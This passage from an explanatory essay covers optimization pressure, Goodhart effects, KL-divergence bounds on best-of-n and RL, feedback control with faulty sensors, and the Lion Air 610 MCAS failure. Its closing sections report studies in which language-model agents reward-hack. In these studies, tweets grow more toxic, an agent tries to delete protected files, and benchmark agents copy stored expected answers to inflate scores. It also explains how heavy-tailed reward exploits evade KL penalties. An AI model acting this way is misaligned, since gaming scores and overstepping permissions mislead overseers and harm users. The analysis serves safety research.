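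In this equation, w is the number of members of the second set that correspond to a given member of the first, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between those members and their counterpart. The covariance term is the change due to selection, where some members now count for more and others for less. The last term contains every other change. *Price's equation made clear* describes these two parts as selection and transmission.

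When the editor picks a draft, no draft changes, so Δz is zero and the covariance accounts for the entire change in the average. In breeding, Δz can also average zero, if the seedlings that beat their parents balance those that fall short. The new variation still matters, because the next round's covariance depends on how much the seedlings vary.

Several other methods resemble breeding. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best of a set of candidate designs, then alters and recombines them to make the next set. In repeated fine-tuning, a developer samples answers from a language model, trains the model on the highest-scoring ones, and samples again from the changed model. Researchers disagree about whether such training leads to answers that the original model would almost never have given. Arthur also classes training a neural network by stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection,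 because each update builds on the current parameters. The comparison is loose, because his recipe requires random variation, whereas a gradient step is computed to reduce the error.

### Ten bits spent in two ways

Keeping the better half of a set is one *bit* of selection, so keeping the best of 1,024 options is ten bits. If the chooser applies all ten bits in a single round to options with normally distributed scores, the winner scores on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean.

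Now suppose a breeder spends them one at a time. Each generation has 1,024 plants, the breeder keeps the half with the higher scores, and those plants produce the next 1,024. The average of the upper half of a normal distribution is

$$2\int_0^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

standard deviations above the mean. If the offspring match their parents on average and vary as widely as the first generation did, each round adds another 0.80, and after ten rounds the average plant is about 8 standard deviations above the original mean. In the original population, roughly one plant in 10¹⁵ would score that high, so finding one by choosing from a fixed pool would take about fifty bits.

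Little of the difference comes from the breeder scoring ten times as many plants. The best of 10,000 plants from the original population would reach only 3.85.

Breeding also changes the split between value and error, depending on what the offspring inherit. Suppose the breeder wants nutritious grain and selects for weight. The offspring inherit extra weight that came from making more starch, but not extra weight that came from wetter soil. The table uses the same units and proportions as the editor's drafts, one part value to three parts error.

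| | Score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,024, chosen once | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Ten rounds, value and error both inherited | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Ten rounds, only value inherited | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Over repeated rounds of selection, errors that are independent in each round average out, while errors that offspring inherit accumulate. In repeated fine-tuning, one judge's mistake on one answer mostly averages out, but a reward model's bias toward padded answers accumulates because the language model can learn to pad.

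The figure of 8 standard deviations depends on three assumptions, one of which is that something restores the variation that selection removes. Keeping the upper half of a normal distribution reduces the standard deviation to 0.60 of its original value. If the breeder just kept halving the first 1,024 plants, the result would again be 3.25 standard deviations.

The arithmetic also assumes full heritability, meaning that offspring keep all of their parents' advantage in score. If they keep half, ten rounds raise the score by 4 standard deviations. If they keep less than about 41%, ten rounds raise it by less than the single choice does. This happens in the last row of the table, where the score rises by only 2 of its own standard deviations, yet the true value still ends up higher than with a single choice. Similarly, if letters that are already correct in Arthur's lock change too often, the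 search loses gains as fast as it makes them and becomes effectively random.

The remaining assumption is that scores stay normally distributed, and related to true value in the same way, far outside the range anyone has checked. Suppose somebody has checked the proxy against true value only within 3 standard deviations of the original mean. A single choice from 1,024 options usually lands just past the edge of that range, and passes 4 standard deviations about three times in a hundred, so the check covers nearly all of the range it needs to. With renewed variation, the average plant leaves the checked range in the fourth round and finishes 5 standard deviations beyond it. The table's figure of 4 for true value is right only if a quarter of every gain is still true value beyond the checked range. By then the plants might be mostly starch, or too heavy to stand up, and the original check could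 not have shown it.

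## Units of optimization pressure: samples, bits and KL divergence

The breeder made ten bits' worth of choices and got plants that would have taken about fifty bits of selection to find in the original field. "Optimization pressure" could refer to either the amount of choosing (ten bits) or how unusual the result was (about fifty bits). Work on language models mostly uses a third quantity, KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point.

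### The rarity of the result

Yudkowsky proposed measuring the result, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs a preference ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline distribution P, which gives the probability of each outcome when no optimizer is at work. Optimization power in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved})}.$$

Suppose eight outcomes, numbered 0 to 7 from worst to best, are equally likely at baseline. Achieving outcome 7 counts as three bits of optimization, outcome 6 as two and outcome 4 as one. With a finely graded ranking, even an outcome drawn at random scores 1.44 bits on average, so a bit or two from a single trial is no sign of an optimizer.

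The measure often doesn't match people's sense of difficulty. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader compared two ways of writing ten million binary digits. In the first task, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet almost any programmer would find this task harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task is harder for a search that can only try random strings and check whether each one passes. Programmers find it easy because they immediately think of a short program for it.

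An optimizer can also have enormous effects while scoring only a few bits. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads. The AI can never score much more than one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, raised several further problems. One is that the score grows with the number of bad options, even when nobody would consider them. An agent that wants to print the smallest possible non-negative integer will print 0. It scores 33 bits with a ten-digit printer and 66 with a twenty-digit printer, though the task is no harder.

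Manheim raised the related objection that a preference ranking depends on how we divide up the space. Suppose a company picks the best of ten districts for a warehouse, which counts as 3.3 bits. If the map splits the best district into 91 equally good plots and leaves the other nine districts whole, 91 of the 100 options are as good as the chosen one, and the same choice counts as 0.14 bits. Manheim was thinking of gradient descent, which explores one region very finely and may never reach the rest. He agreed that the measure gives some insight but did not see how to apply it to continuous systems.

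Armstrong also showed that the bits don't average sensibly. An even chance of outcome 7 or outcome 4 averages two bits, the same as a certain outcome 6. If outcome 7 is ten trillion times as valuable as the others, the gamble is far better than outcome 6, but it still averages two bits because the bits depend only on how the outcomes are ranked. Using numerical utilities creates a different problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines a utility-based version in which each extra bit is an extra unit of expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the optimization power.

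### From bits to KL divergence

KL divergence compares two distributions over the same options. If P is the base policy's distribution over answers and Q is the new policy's, then

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

For each answer x, Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more likely the answer has become, and the formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over the answers the new policy gives. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

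Now suppose Q is a pure filter. It keeps only the answers in some set E, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Every answer in E becomes 1/P(E) times as likely, so the logarithm is the same for all of them, and

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \log\frac{1}{P(E)} = -\log P(E).$$

If E is the set of outcomes at least as good as some level, this equals Yudkowsky's figure for reaching that level. Keeping the longer half of a large pile of drafts is one bit of optimization by either measure.

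Any other policy that always produces outputs in E has a larger KL divergence, equal to −log P(E) plus the policy's divergence from the pure filter. For example, a chatbot that always gives the same excellent answer is further from its base policy than one that gives excellent answers in the same relative proportions as the base policy.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let u be an answer's rank on the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the base policy u is uniform. The highest of n ranks falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, and

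$$D_{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The first term comes from the factor n. The second is n − 1 times the average of log u under the new density, which is −1/n.

| n | log₂ n | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Average rarity of the winner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 10.8 |
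| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 16.7 |

The last column applies Yudkowsky's measure to each winner and averages the results. The KL divergence is lower than log n because the best of n answers isn't always in the top 1/n of all answers. The best of a thousand is in the top thousandth only 63% of the time, and otherwise ranks a little lower. For large n the difference approaches one nat. Keeping the best of 1,024 answers, or "ten bits of selection", therefore corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.6 bits. The choice of convention matters little as long as people don't compare one person's log₂ n with another's KL divergence.

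The formula is exact only if ties are impossible and no single answer has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) shows that in general it is an upper bound. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the proxy prefers "yes". The best of four is "yes" 15 times out of 16, which is a divergence of 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, but the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000. The same happens when the proxy is a pass or fail on a set of tests and half the answers pass. The formula is close to exact for long free-form answers scored by a reward model, because they hardly ever repeat or tie.

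### The largest gain for a given KL

How much can the average true value rise if the KL divergence is at most K? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for the case in which true value V is normal under the base policy, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the answers:

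$$E_Q[f] \le D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log E_P\!\left[e^f\right].$$

The right side minus the left side is itself a KL divergence, that of Q from a version of P reweighted by e^f, so it can't be negative. Now choose f = t(V − μ) for some positive t. Under the base policy the average of e^f is then e^(t²σ²/2). Writing Δ for the gain in average value and dividing by t, we get

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

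The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Raising the average by d standard deviations therefore takes at least d²/2 nats, which is 0.5 nats for one standard deviation and 4.5 nats for three.

The algebra is the same as for the √(2 ln n) bound on the best of n, with K in place of ln n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about one nat below ln n, so the new bound is tighter. For the best of 1,000, the new bound is 3.44 standard deviations, the old bound is 3.72, and the actual value is 3.24.

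A policy reaches the bound exactly if it multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(tV) and rescales. This is called exponential tilting, and it gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence whatever the distribution of scores. Tilting by a proxy is also the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common way to train chatbots, in which the trainer maximizes

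$$E[U] - \beta D_{KL}.$$

In some settings, best-of-n comes close to the policy that maximizes expected reward for a given KL divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that when the reward is a sum of local terms, the per-token divergence between the two policies goes to zero as outputs get longer. For a single choice, the two policies coincide only if the reward's probability density rises exponentially up to a maximum reward. Two policies with equal KL can therefore favour different answers even when both optimize the same proxy.

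The √(2K) bound limits gains in both the proxy and true value, as long as each is normally distributed under the base policy. It doesn't guarantee that true value will rise at all. Without normality, other bounds apply. For a reward between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of R√(K/2). This limit reaches R at two nats, so it is uninformative from that point on.

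Aouad and colleagues also ask how much the gain depends on the data behind the proxy. In their model there is a large set of possible answers whose true values are independent and normal. Any given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The designer knows only the results of M pairwise comparisons, selected without knowledge of the values. Then

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

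The second limit follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The designer has learned nothing about answers outside the data, so choosing one of them gives only the average value. At best, the designer can find the best relevant answer in the data, and the argument for the best of n then gives the logarithm. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the bound.

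If every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 300,000 comparisons cap the gain at 5.2 standard deviations, and three million cap it at 5.6. The paper recommends scaling the budget K with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. In its experiments, the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M).

The theory explains why gains level off but not why true value falls, because the cap never decreases as K increases. It also rules out generalization, since it assumes that a comparison between two answers carries no information about a third. Real reward models are useful only because they do generalize. The parameter p partly accounts for generalization, but nobody can determine its value by inspecting a dataset.

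### Where KL divergence misleads

A policy can have a large KL divergence from the base policy without being better or worse. Suppose a report contains twenty places where the base policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms. A policy that always picks the first has a KL divergence of twenty bits, about as much as keeping the best report in a million, but its reports are no better. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in an experiment with reward models that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n, and changes like these may be part of the reason.

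A small KL divergence can also accompany a large increase in harmful behavior. If an agent with access to a company's files deletes the backups in one run out of a thousand, and training raises this to one in a hundred, the KL divergence from that change is 0.014 nats. Keeping the best of four answers produces a KL divergence 45 times as large.

A KL figure also doesn't show whether true value has already peaked. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the average true value of the best of n answers, as ranked by the proxy, has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded true value, which is too general. Suppose answers have value 1 if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles on the proxy or in the top 0.1%, and value 0 otherwise. The average value is 0.40 for a single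 answer, 0.61 for the best of three, 0.07 for the best of thirty and 0.63 for the best of a thousand. The theorem needs a further condition, for example that true value rises and then falls as proxy rank increases. Under that condition, once average true value starts to fall, more selection won't raise it again.

#### Heavy tails

The average proxy score can also rise greatly while the KL divergence stays near zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average score above the target and a divergence below the limit. They construct such a policy by making very high scores slightly more frequent and otherwise leaving the base policy unchanged.

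The heavy-tailed error from the fixed-pool example exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and is independent of true value. Suppose a new policy gives answers with error above a threshold t more often than the base policy does, but keeps the relative frequencies the same among those answers and among the rest.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy score |
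|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15 |

In every row, the average true value is exactly the same as before training. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would take at least 150 nats.

This is the KL form of "catastrophic Goodhart", and it matters because developers rely on KL penalties to prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues show that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty gains more and more true value as the penalty weakens. In the heavy-tailed case, low-KL policies with huge scores exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would grow together. Capping the reward removes the problem in this form, since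 the proof needs scores with no upper limit.

The researchers also looked for exploits of this kind in Starling 7B-alpha, the reward model whose scores had looked roughly normally distributed, using an algorithm that searches for high-scoring token strings. The best string it found was so unnatural that a chatbot's chance of producing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher. The KL penalty would therefore have been effective against the exploits this search could find, but an exploit in fluent English would have required a much smaller KL divergence.

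#### Actions and the states they lead to

For an agent that takes many steps, developers must also choose which distributions to compare. They usually compare the probabilities of actions at each step. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how this goes wrong in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy gives insulin, the true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions look much like the base policy's, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

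They compared penalties on changes in actions with penalties on changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand, and that of a policy trained on the proxy without a penalty was −599 thousand. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy, while a KL penalty on occupancy gave −48.9 thousand. Both penalized results use the best penalty strength for that kind of penalty, which a designer who could not see the true reward would have had to guess. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

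One problem with comparing actions is that a small average divergence per step can hide a large total. Divergences of 0.01 nats at each of a thousand steps add up to 10 nats over the whole run. The distribution of states at any moment can't differ by more than that total, but 10 nats allows a large difference.

Laidlaw and colleagues would also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of Q(x)/P(x) under the new policy, minus one. Because χ² uses the ratio itself rather than its logarithm, it penalizes answers that were very rare under the original policy much more heavily. In the last row of the heavy-tailed table, KL is 0.0003 nats and χ² is about 100 million. This protection has a limit, since χ² could also go to zero if the error were so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite.

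The case for χ² is a theorem. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The guarantee is weak because it assumes nothing about tails. Suppose proxy and true value are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, which makes the proxy much better than word count. Keeping the top tenth by proxy raises mean true value by 1.58 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only 0.50. Keeping the top hundredth raises it by 2.40, but the theorem does not guarantee any gain. With a correlation of 0.5, it does not guarantee any gain even when we keep the top half.

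### Scores, steps and information

The proxy score is another possible unit, and the easiest to record. But a reward model's scores have no natural zero or scale, since its training depends only on differences between scores. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation under the base policy gives them a scale, but doesn't make different optimizers comparable. In the breeder's table, two cases had the same rise in true value but scores of 16 and 4.

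Training steps, samples and computing time measure the resources an optimizer uses. In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader wanted to reserve "power" for effects on the world, whatever produced them, and to use "effort" or "pressure" for the work of a particular search, such as the number of training rounds times the resources each one uses. Another complained that Yudkowsky's measure in bits doesn't count trials. Effort is easier to measure than power, but its effect depends on the method. A thousand gradient steps can change a network greatly, or hardly at all if the step size is tiny.

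One can also count the information that reaches the optimizer. If a training episode ends in a pass or a fail, the result carries at most one bit, and less when it is predictable. With a 1% success rate, it carries 0.08 bits on average. Ten thousand pass/fail episodes therefore provide at most ten thousand bits, regardless of how long the policy's outputs are.

A bit of feedback can yield much less than a bit of selection. Finding the best of 1,024 answers by pairwise comparison takes 1,023 comparisons, because every other answer has to lose at least once. Each comparison gives at most one bit of feedback, so this process uses up to 1,023 bits of feedback to achieve ten bits of selection. The logarithm in the cap on gains from M comparisons reflects the same inefficiency.

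### Controllers and their baselines

All of these measures except effort and feedback need a baseline. A language model has a base policy from which anyone can draw samples, but for a thermostat, as Demski pointed out, somebody has to invent one. The total also depends on how often we count. Suppose that without control the temperature would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 10°C and 30°C, and the thermostat keeps it within a one-degree band. That gives 4.3 bits at any one moment. Counting once an hour gives 104 bits a day if the uncontrolled temperature in each hour were independent of the last, and far fewer if it drifted slowly. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noticed the same problem with a robot that solves a puzzle. If solving it once counts as three bits, solving it twice counts as six, although the robot is no more capable.

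Armstrong's deepest criticism also concerned the baseline. We want to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the optimizer. But outcomes are complete states of the world, and a world that contains the optimizer is never in the same state as one that doesn't. So before we can say that the optimizer reached an outcome that had a one-in-eight chance without it, we have to decide which differences between the two worlds to ignore. It is natural to ignore everything except the temperature when the optimizer is a thermostat, but no choice is obvious for a system that changes much of its surroundings.

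In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a limit on controllers that avoids part of this problem, because it compares a controller with feedback to one without. It uses entropy, written H, which measures in bits how uncertain a quantity is. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the reading that determines the action. The limit is

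$$H(X) - H(X') \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

Here ΔH_open is the most that any single fixed action can reduce uncertainty from any starting distribution. I(X;C) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which the reading reduces uncertainty about the state.

The proof starts with the controller's reading, which reduces the average uncertainty about the state to H(X) − I(X;C). The controller then takes one action, which removes at most ΔH_open more. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open.

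Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and a controller meant to turn it off can either flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller has no information about the lamp's initial state, neither action reduces the uncertainty about whether the lamp ends up on or off. A perfect sensor supplies one bit, which is enough to turn the lamp off every time. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, and a controller that follows it leaves the lamp off 90% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty by the same amount. A sensor matters less for reducing uncertainty about the temperature of a heated room, because leaving the heater on brings the room to 30°C from any starting temperature.

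In the heater example, entropy also doesn't depend on which temperature the occupants prefer, which limits its use as a unit for Goodhart arguments. A room always at 30°C is as predictable as one always at 20°C. Likewise, a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high carries as much information as a correct one, and lets the thermostat hold the room just as steadily at the wrong temperature.

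## Feedback control on a biased measurement

A heater that follows a thermometer reading two degrees low makes the room two degrees too warm and then stops. This is unlike the editor's case, where harder selection widened the gap between length and quality. To see where the difference comes from, take a room on a day when it is 0°C outside. Let x be its temperature and u the heater's output in degrees per hour. The room loses heat in proportion to its warmth, so

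$$\dot{x} = -ax + u,$$

where the dot means the rate of change. The sensor reading is

$$y = cx + b,$$

with c = 1 and b = 0 if the sensor is accurate. The controller compares the reading with a target r and adjusts the heater:

$$\dot{u} = k(r - y).$$

The output rises while the reading is below the target and falls while it is above. The *gain* k sets how quickly.

The room is at rest only when neither x nor u is changing. The last equation then requires y = r, which gives

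$$x = \frac{r-b}{c}.$$

For a target of 20°C and a sensor that reads 2 degrees low (b = −2), the room settles at 22°C. If someone opens a window and the draught removes 3 degrees an hour, the heater's output rises to match, the reading returns to 20°C and the room returns to 22°C. The loop cancels steady disturbances to the room, but the sensor's error still shifts the room's temperature by its full amount.

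### When the error stays bounded

Whether the room ever reaches that resting point is a separate question. Let e be its distance from the resting temperature. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the others gives

$$\ddot{e} + a\dot{e} + kc\,e = 0,$$

whose solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), with

$$\lambda = \frac{-a \pm \sqrt{a^2 - 4kc}}{2}.$$

Every solution decays if a and kc are both positive. The first condition holds because a warm room leaks heat. With a positive gain, the second holds if the reading rises as the room warms. So a controller can work with an inaccurate proxy if the proxy moves in the right direction and its bias stays within limits.

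Suppose a is 0.5 per hour. With a gain of 0.03, the remaining distance eventually halves every 10 hours, and with a gain of 0.06, every 3.5 hours. With either gain, the room ends up at 22°C. If "more pressure" means a higher gain, it gets the room to the same wrong temperature sooner.

High gains cause other problems. With k = 0.5, a room that starts cold overshoots to nearly 29°C before it settles at 22. If the sensor also lags by a quarter of an hour, the swings grow instead of dying away when the gain is above about 2. A high gain can also amplify the error from a changing bias. If b wanders between −2 and 2, the long-run error stays within 2 degrees at the two lower gains, but at k = 0.5 it can reach 3.8 degrees when the bias switches in time with the room's swings.

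### How the loop fails

The table shows where the room settles with different sensor faults, if the heater at full power can hold it at 40°C.

| Sensor | Target 20°C | Target 25°C |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 2 degrees low | 22 | 27 |
| Reads 10% low | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| Heater also warms the sensor | 16 | 20 |
| Stuck at 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Reads backwards | 0 or 40 | 0 or 40 |

The error is the same at every target if the offset is fixed, but grows in proportion to the target if there is a scale error (c = 0.9).

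In the third row, the heater stands close to the sensor, so effort moves the reading directly as well as through the room:

$$y = x + b + mu.$$

At rest u = ax, and setting y equal to r gives

$$x = \frac{r-b}{1+am}.$$

The table uses m = 0.5 and b = 0. At a target of 20°C, the room stops warming at 16°C, and the heater's effect on the sensor adds the other 4 degrees to the reading. The shortfall is always a fifth of the target, so it grows as the target rises. The writer's padding caused the same problem for the manager.

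A stuck sensor corresponds to c = 0. The gap between target and reading never changes, so the heater's output climbs at a constant rate until it reaches its maximum. The final temperature then depends on the heater's power, not on the target. With k = 0.06, a heater that had been holding the room at 20°C takes about 33 hours to reach full power, and doubling the gain halves that time.

If c is negative, one of the two values of λ is positive and the temperature error keeps growing. For example, a sensor that reads 40 − x is correct at 20°C, but when the room gets a degree too warm, the reading falls, the heater produces more heat and the room gets warmer still. The error doubles about every 7 hours at a gain of 0.06, and about every 4 hours at 0.12. A room that starts out too cool ends up at the outdoor temperature.

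### Raising the target each time

A set point protects the room only while it is fixed. Suppose a supervisor raises the target by one degree whenever the reading comes close to it. The loop is stable, so the reading gets close to each new target in a finite time, and the supervisor raises it again. Eventually the target passes the highest reading the heater can produce. From then on the reading never reaches the target, and the heater stays at full power. The heater, sensor and controller are unchanged, but together with the supervisor they now maximize the reading, and the room ends at 40°C, as it did with the stuck sensor.

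Feedback control can even produce a worse result than maximizing the reading. Suppose the sensor's electronics overheat, so that its reading rises to 30 as the room warms and then starts to fall. An optimizer that maximizes the reading would stop warming the room at the peak. A controller with a target of 31 would keep warming it, because the falling reading widens the gap to the target and the controller responds by adding more heat.

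A manager who raises the word target from 1,000 to 1,200 to 1,400, each time the writer meets it, is in the same position as this supervisor. Each target is moderate, but the sequence amounts to asking for as many words as the writer can produce.

### Lion Air 610

A controller with a bounded error and a limit on its actions can still be unsafe. Lion Air flight 610 had such a controller. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

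The aircraft had two sensors for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the two sensors' readings differed by a constant amount, about 21 degrees, for the whole flight. The faulty left sensor fed flight software called MCAS. When the measured angle was too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles.

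In the notation of the room example, c was 1 and b was 21 degrees. At one point during the flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3. The error was bounded, but the reading would not fall below the software's threshold until the true angle was 21 degrees below that threshold. An aircraft heading for the wrong angle may hit the ground before anyone notices the error, whereas a room can stay at the wrong temperature until someone does.

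Boeing also limited how far each activation could move the stabilizer. The original limit was 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, a movement that takes a little over nine seconds at the normal rate. The pilots could stop an activation with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but using the switches also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again and could move the stabilizer by the full limit again, with no limit on the total movement across activations.

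If activation i moves the stabilizer by dᵢ and the pilots then move it back by pᵢ, the aircraft is out of trim after n rounds by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - p_i).$$

The nose-down trim stays small only if the pilots keep reversing as much of it as the software adds. The captain roughly managed this for several minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 manual nose-up inputs. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. In the last minute, the software trimmed the nose down for a total of about 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. He ended up pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force and could not hold the altitude. The certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull.

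Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would trim each one out. On that assumption, every term of the sum is zero. The simulator tests covered the 0.6-degree limit at high speed but not the 2.5-degree limit at low speed. The tests also left out the false sensor reading, which on the real flight set off several other warnings at once and added to the crew's workload.

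A different crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before, with the same 21-degree difference. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem, then switched off the electric trim and used the hand wheel until they landed. The sensor error remained, but its reading no longer moved the stabilizer. The captain's report did not mention the switches, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. According to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019), KNKT's investigators named mechanical and design problems together with poor pilot training.

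Limiting each step is therefore no substitute for limiting the whole loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language-model agents, which can keep calling tools and reacting to the results indefinitely. Developers can cap the number of turns, the time or the budget, but a cap helps only if it covers the feedback path.

### Language models in feedback loops

A language model can respond to feedback without further training by acting, reading the result and acting again. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues identified one way this can go wrong, which they called in-context reward hacking. Wan, Chen and colleagues define it in *LCO* (2026) as later behaviour that is more helpful for the given task than the model's first attempt, but less safe.

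The first mechanism is *output refinement*, in which the model revises a piece of text in response to feedback. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 run a Twitter account and rewrite its tweets for engagement, the tweets became more toxic. The second is *policy refinement*, in which the model changes its strategy. In their experiments, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

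Wan and colleagues tested both mechanisms on four models. They measured how often toxicity trended upwards over successive rounds of tweet writing:

| Model | Runs with rising toxicity | Runs with unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

If the rounds had no effect, toxicity would still drift upwards in about half the runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence by itself. However, a test that also used the strength of each trend found a significant rise. The evidence for the other three is stronger. The tweet task has no set point, because the goal in each round is more engagement than in the last, as with the supervisor's rising target. A safety check on the first tweet alone would miss the trend.

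The last column comes from a separate set of tasks with simulated tools, where another model judged whether the agent's actions were unsafe. Wan and colleagues varied how many errors the tools could return. With GPT-3.5, the share of unsafe runs rose from 10% with no errors to 32% with up to two, then fell to 8% with up to three. The researchers suspect that frequent errors made the agent give up before it did anything harmful. GPT-4's rate was highest with no errors. An obstacle can therefore lead a model to a worse strategy, but adding obstacles doesn't reliably increase harm.

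In GPT-4's runs, competition between agents did not make toxicity rise more often. Toxicity rose in 69% of runs when several agents saw the most engaging tweet from each round and wrote the next one in response, compared with 76% when a single agent worked alone.

Wan and colleagues' remedy makes selection part of the feedback loop. The model lists safety constraints for the task, then generates several candidate actions and recombines them. A second model chooses among the results or stops the run if none is acceptable. This cut the share of GPT-4's runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 37%. It also reduced unsafe actions, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the paper reports GPT-4's rate with the remedy as 7% in one comparison and 0.7% in another.

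*COBALT* (2026) tested a close counterpart of the faulty sensors by giving models incorrect test results for the programs they were writing. The models could change only their code, not the tests, and even the latest models often changed the code to fit the wrong feedback. The feedback loop works as it should, but the program settles where it satisfies the faulty test, much as the room settles at 22°C.

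*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case that is more like the heater next to the sensor. Agents in a benchmark found stored results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers, which raised their scores without improving their ability to do the task. The developers discovered this because the benchmark happened to include a case that no honest agent could pass, and some agents passed it. The same check would work in the room. If the reading rises when the heater runs with its heat vented outside, the heater is warming the sensor directly.

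### Whether language models hold a set point

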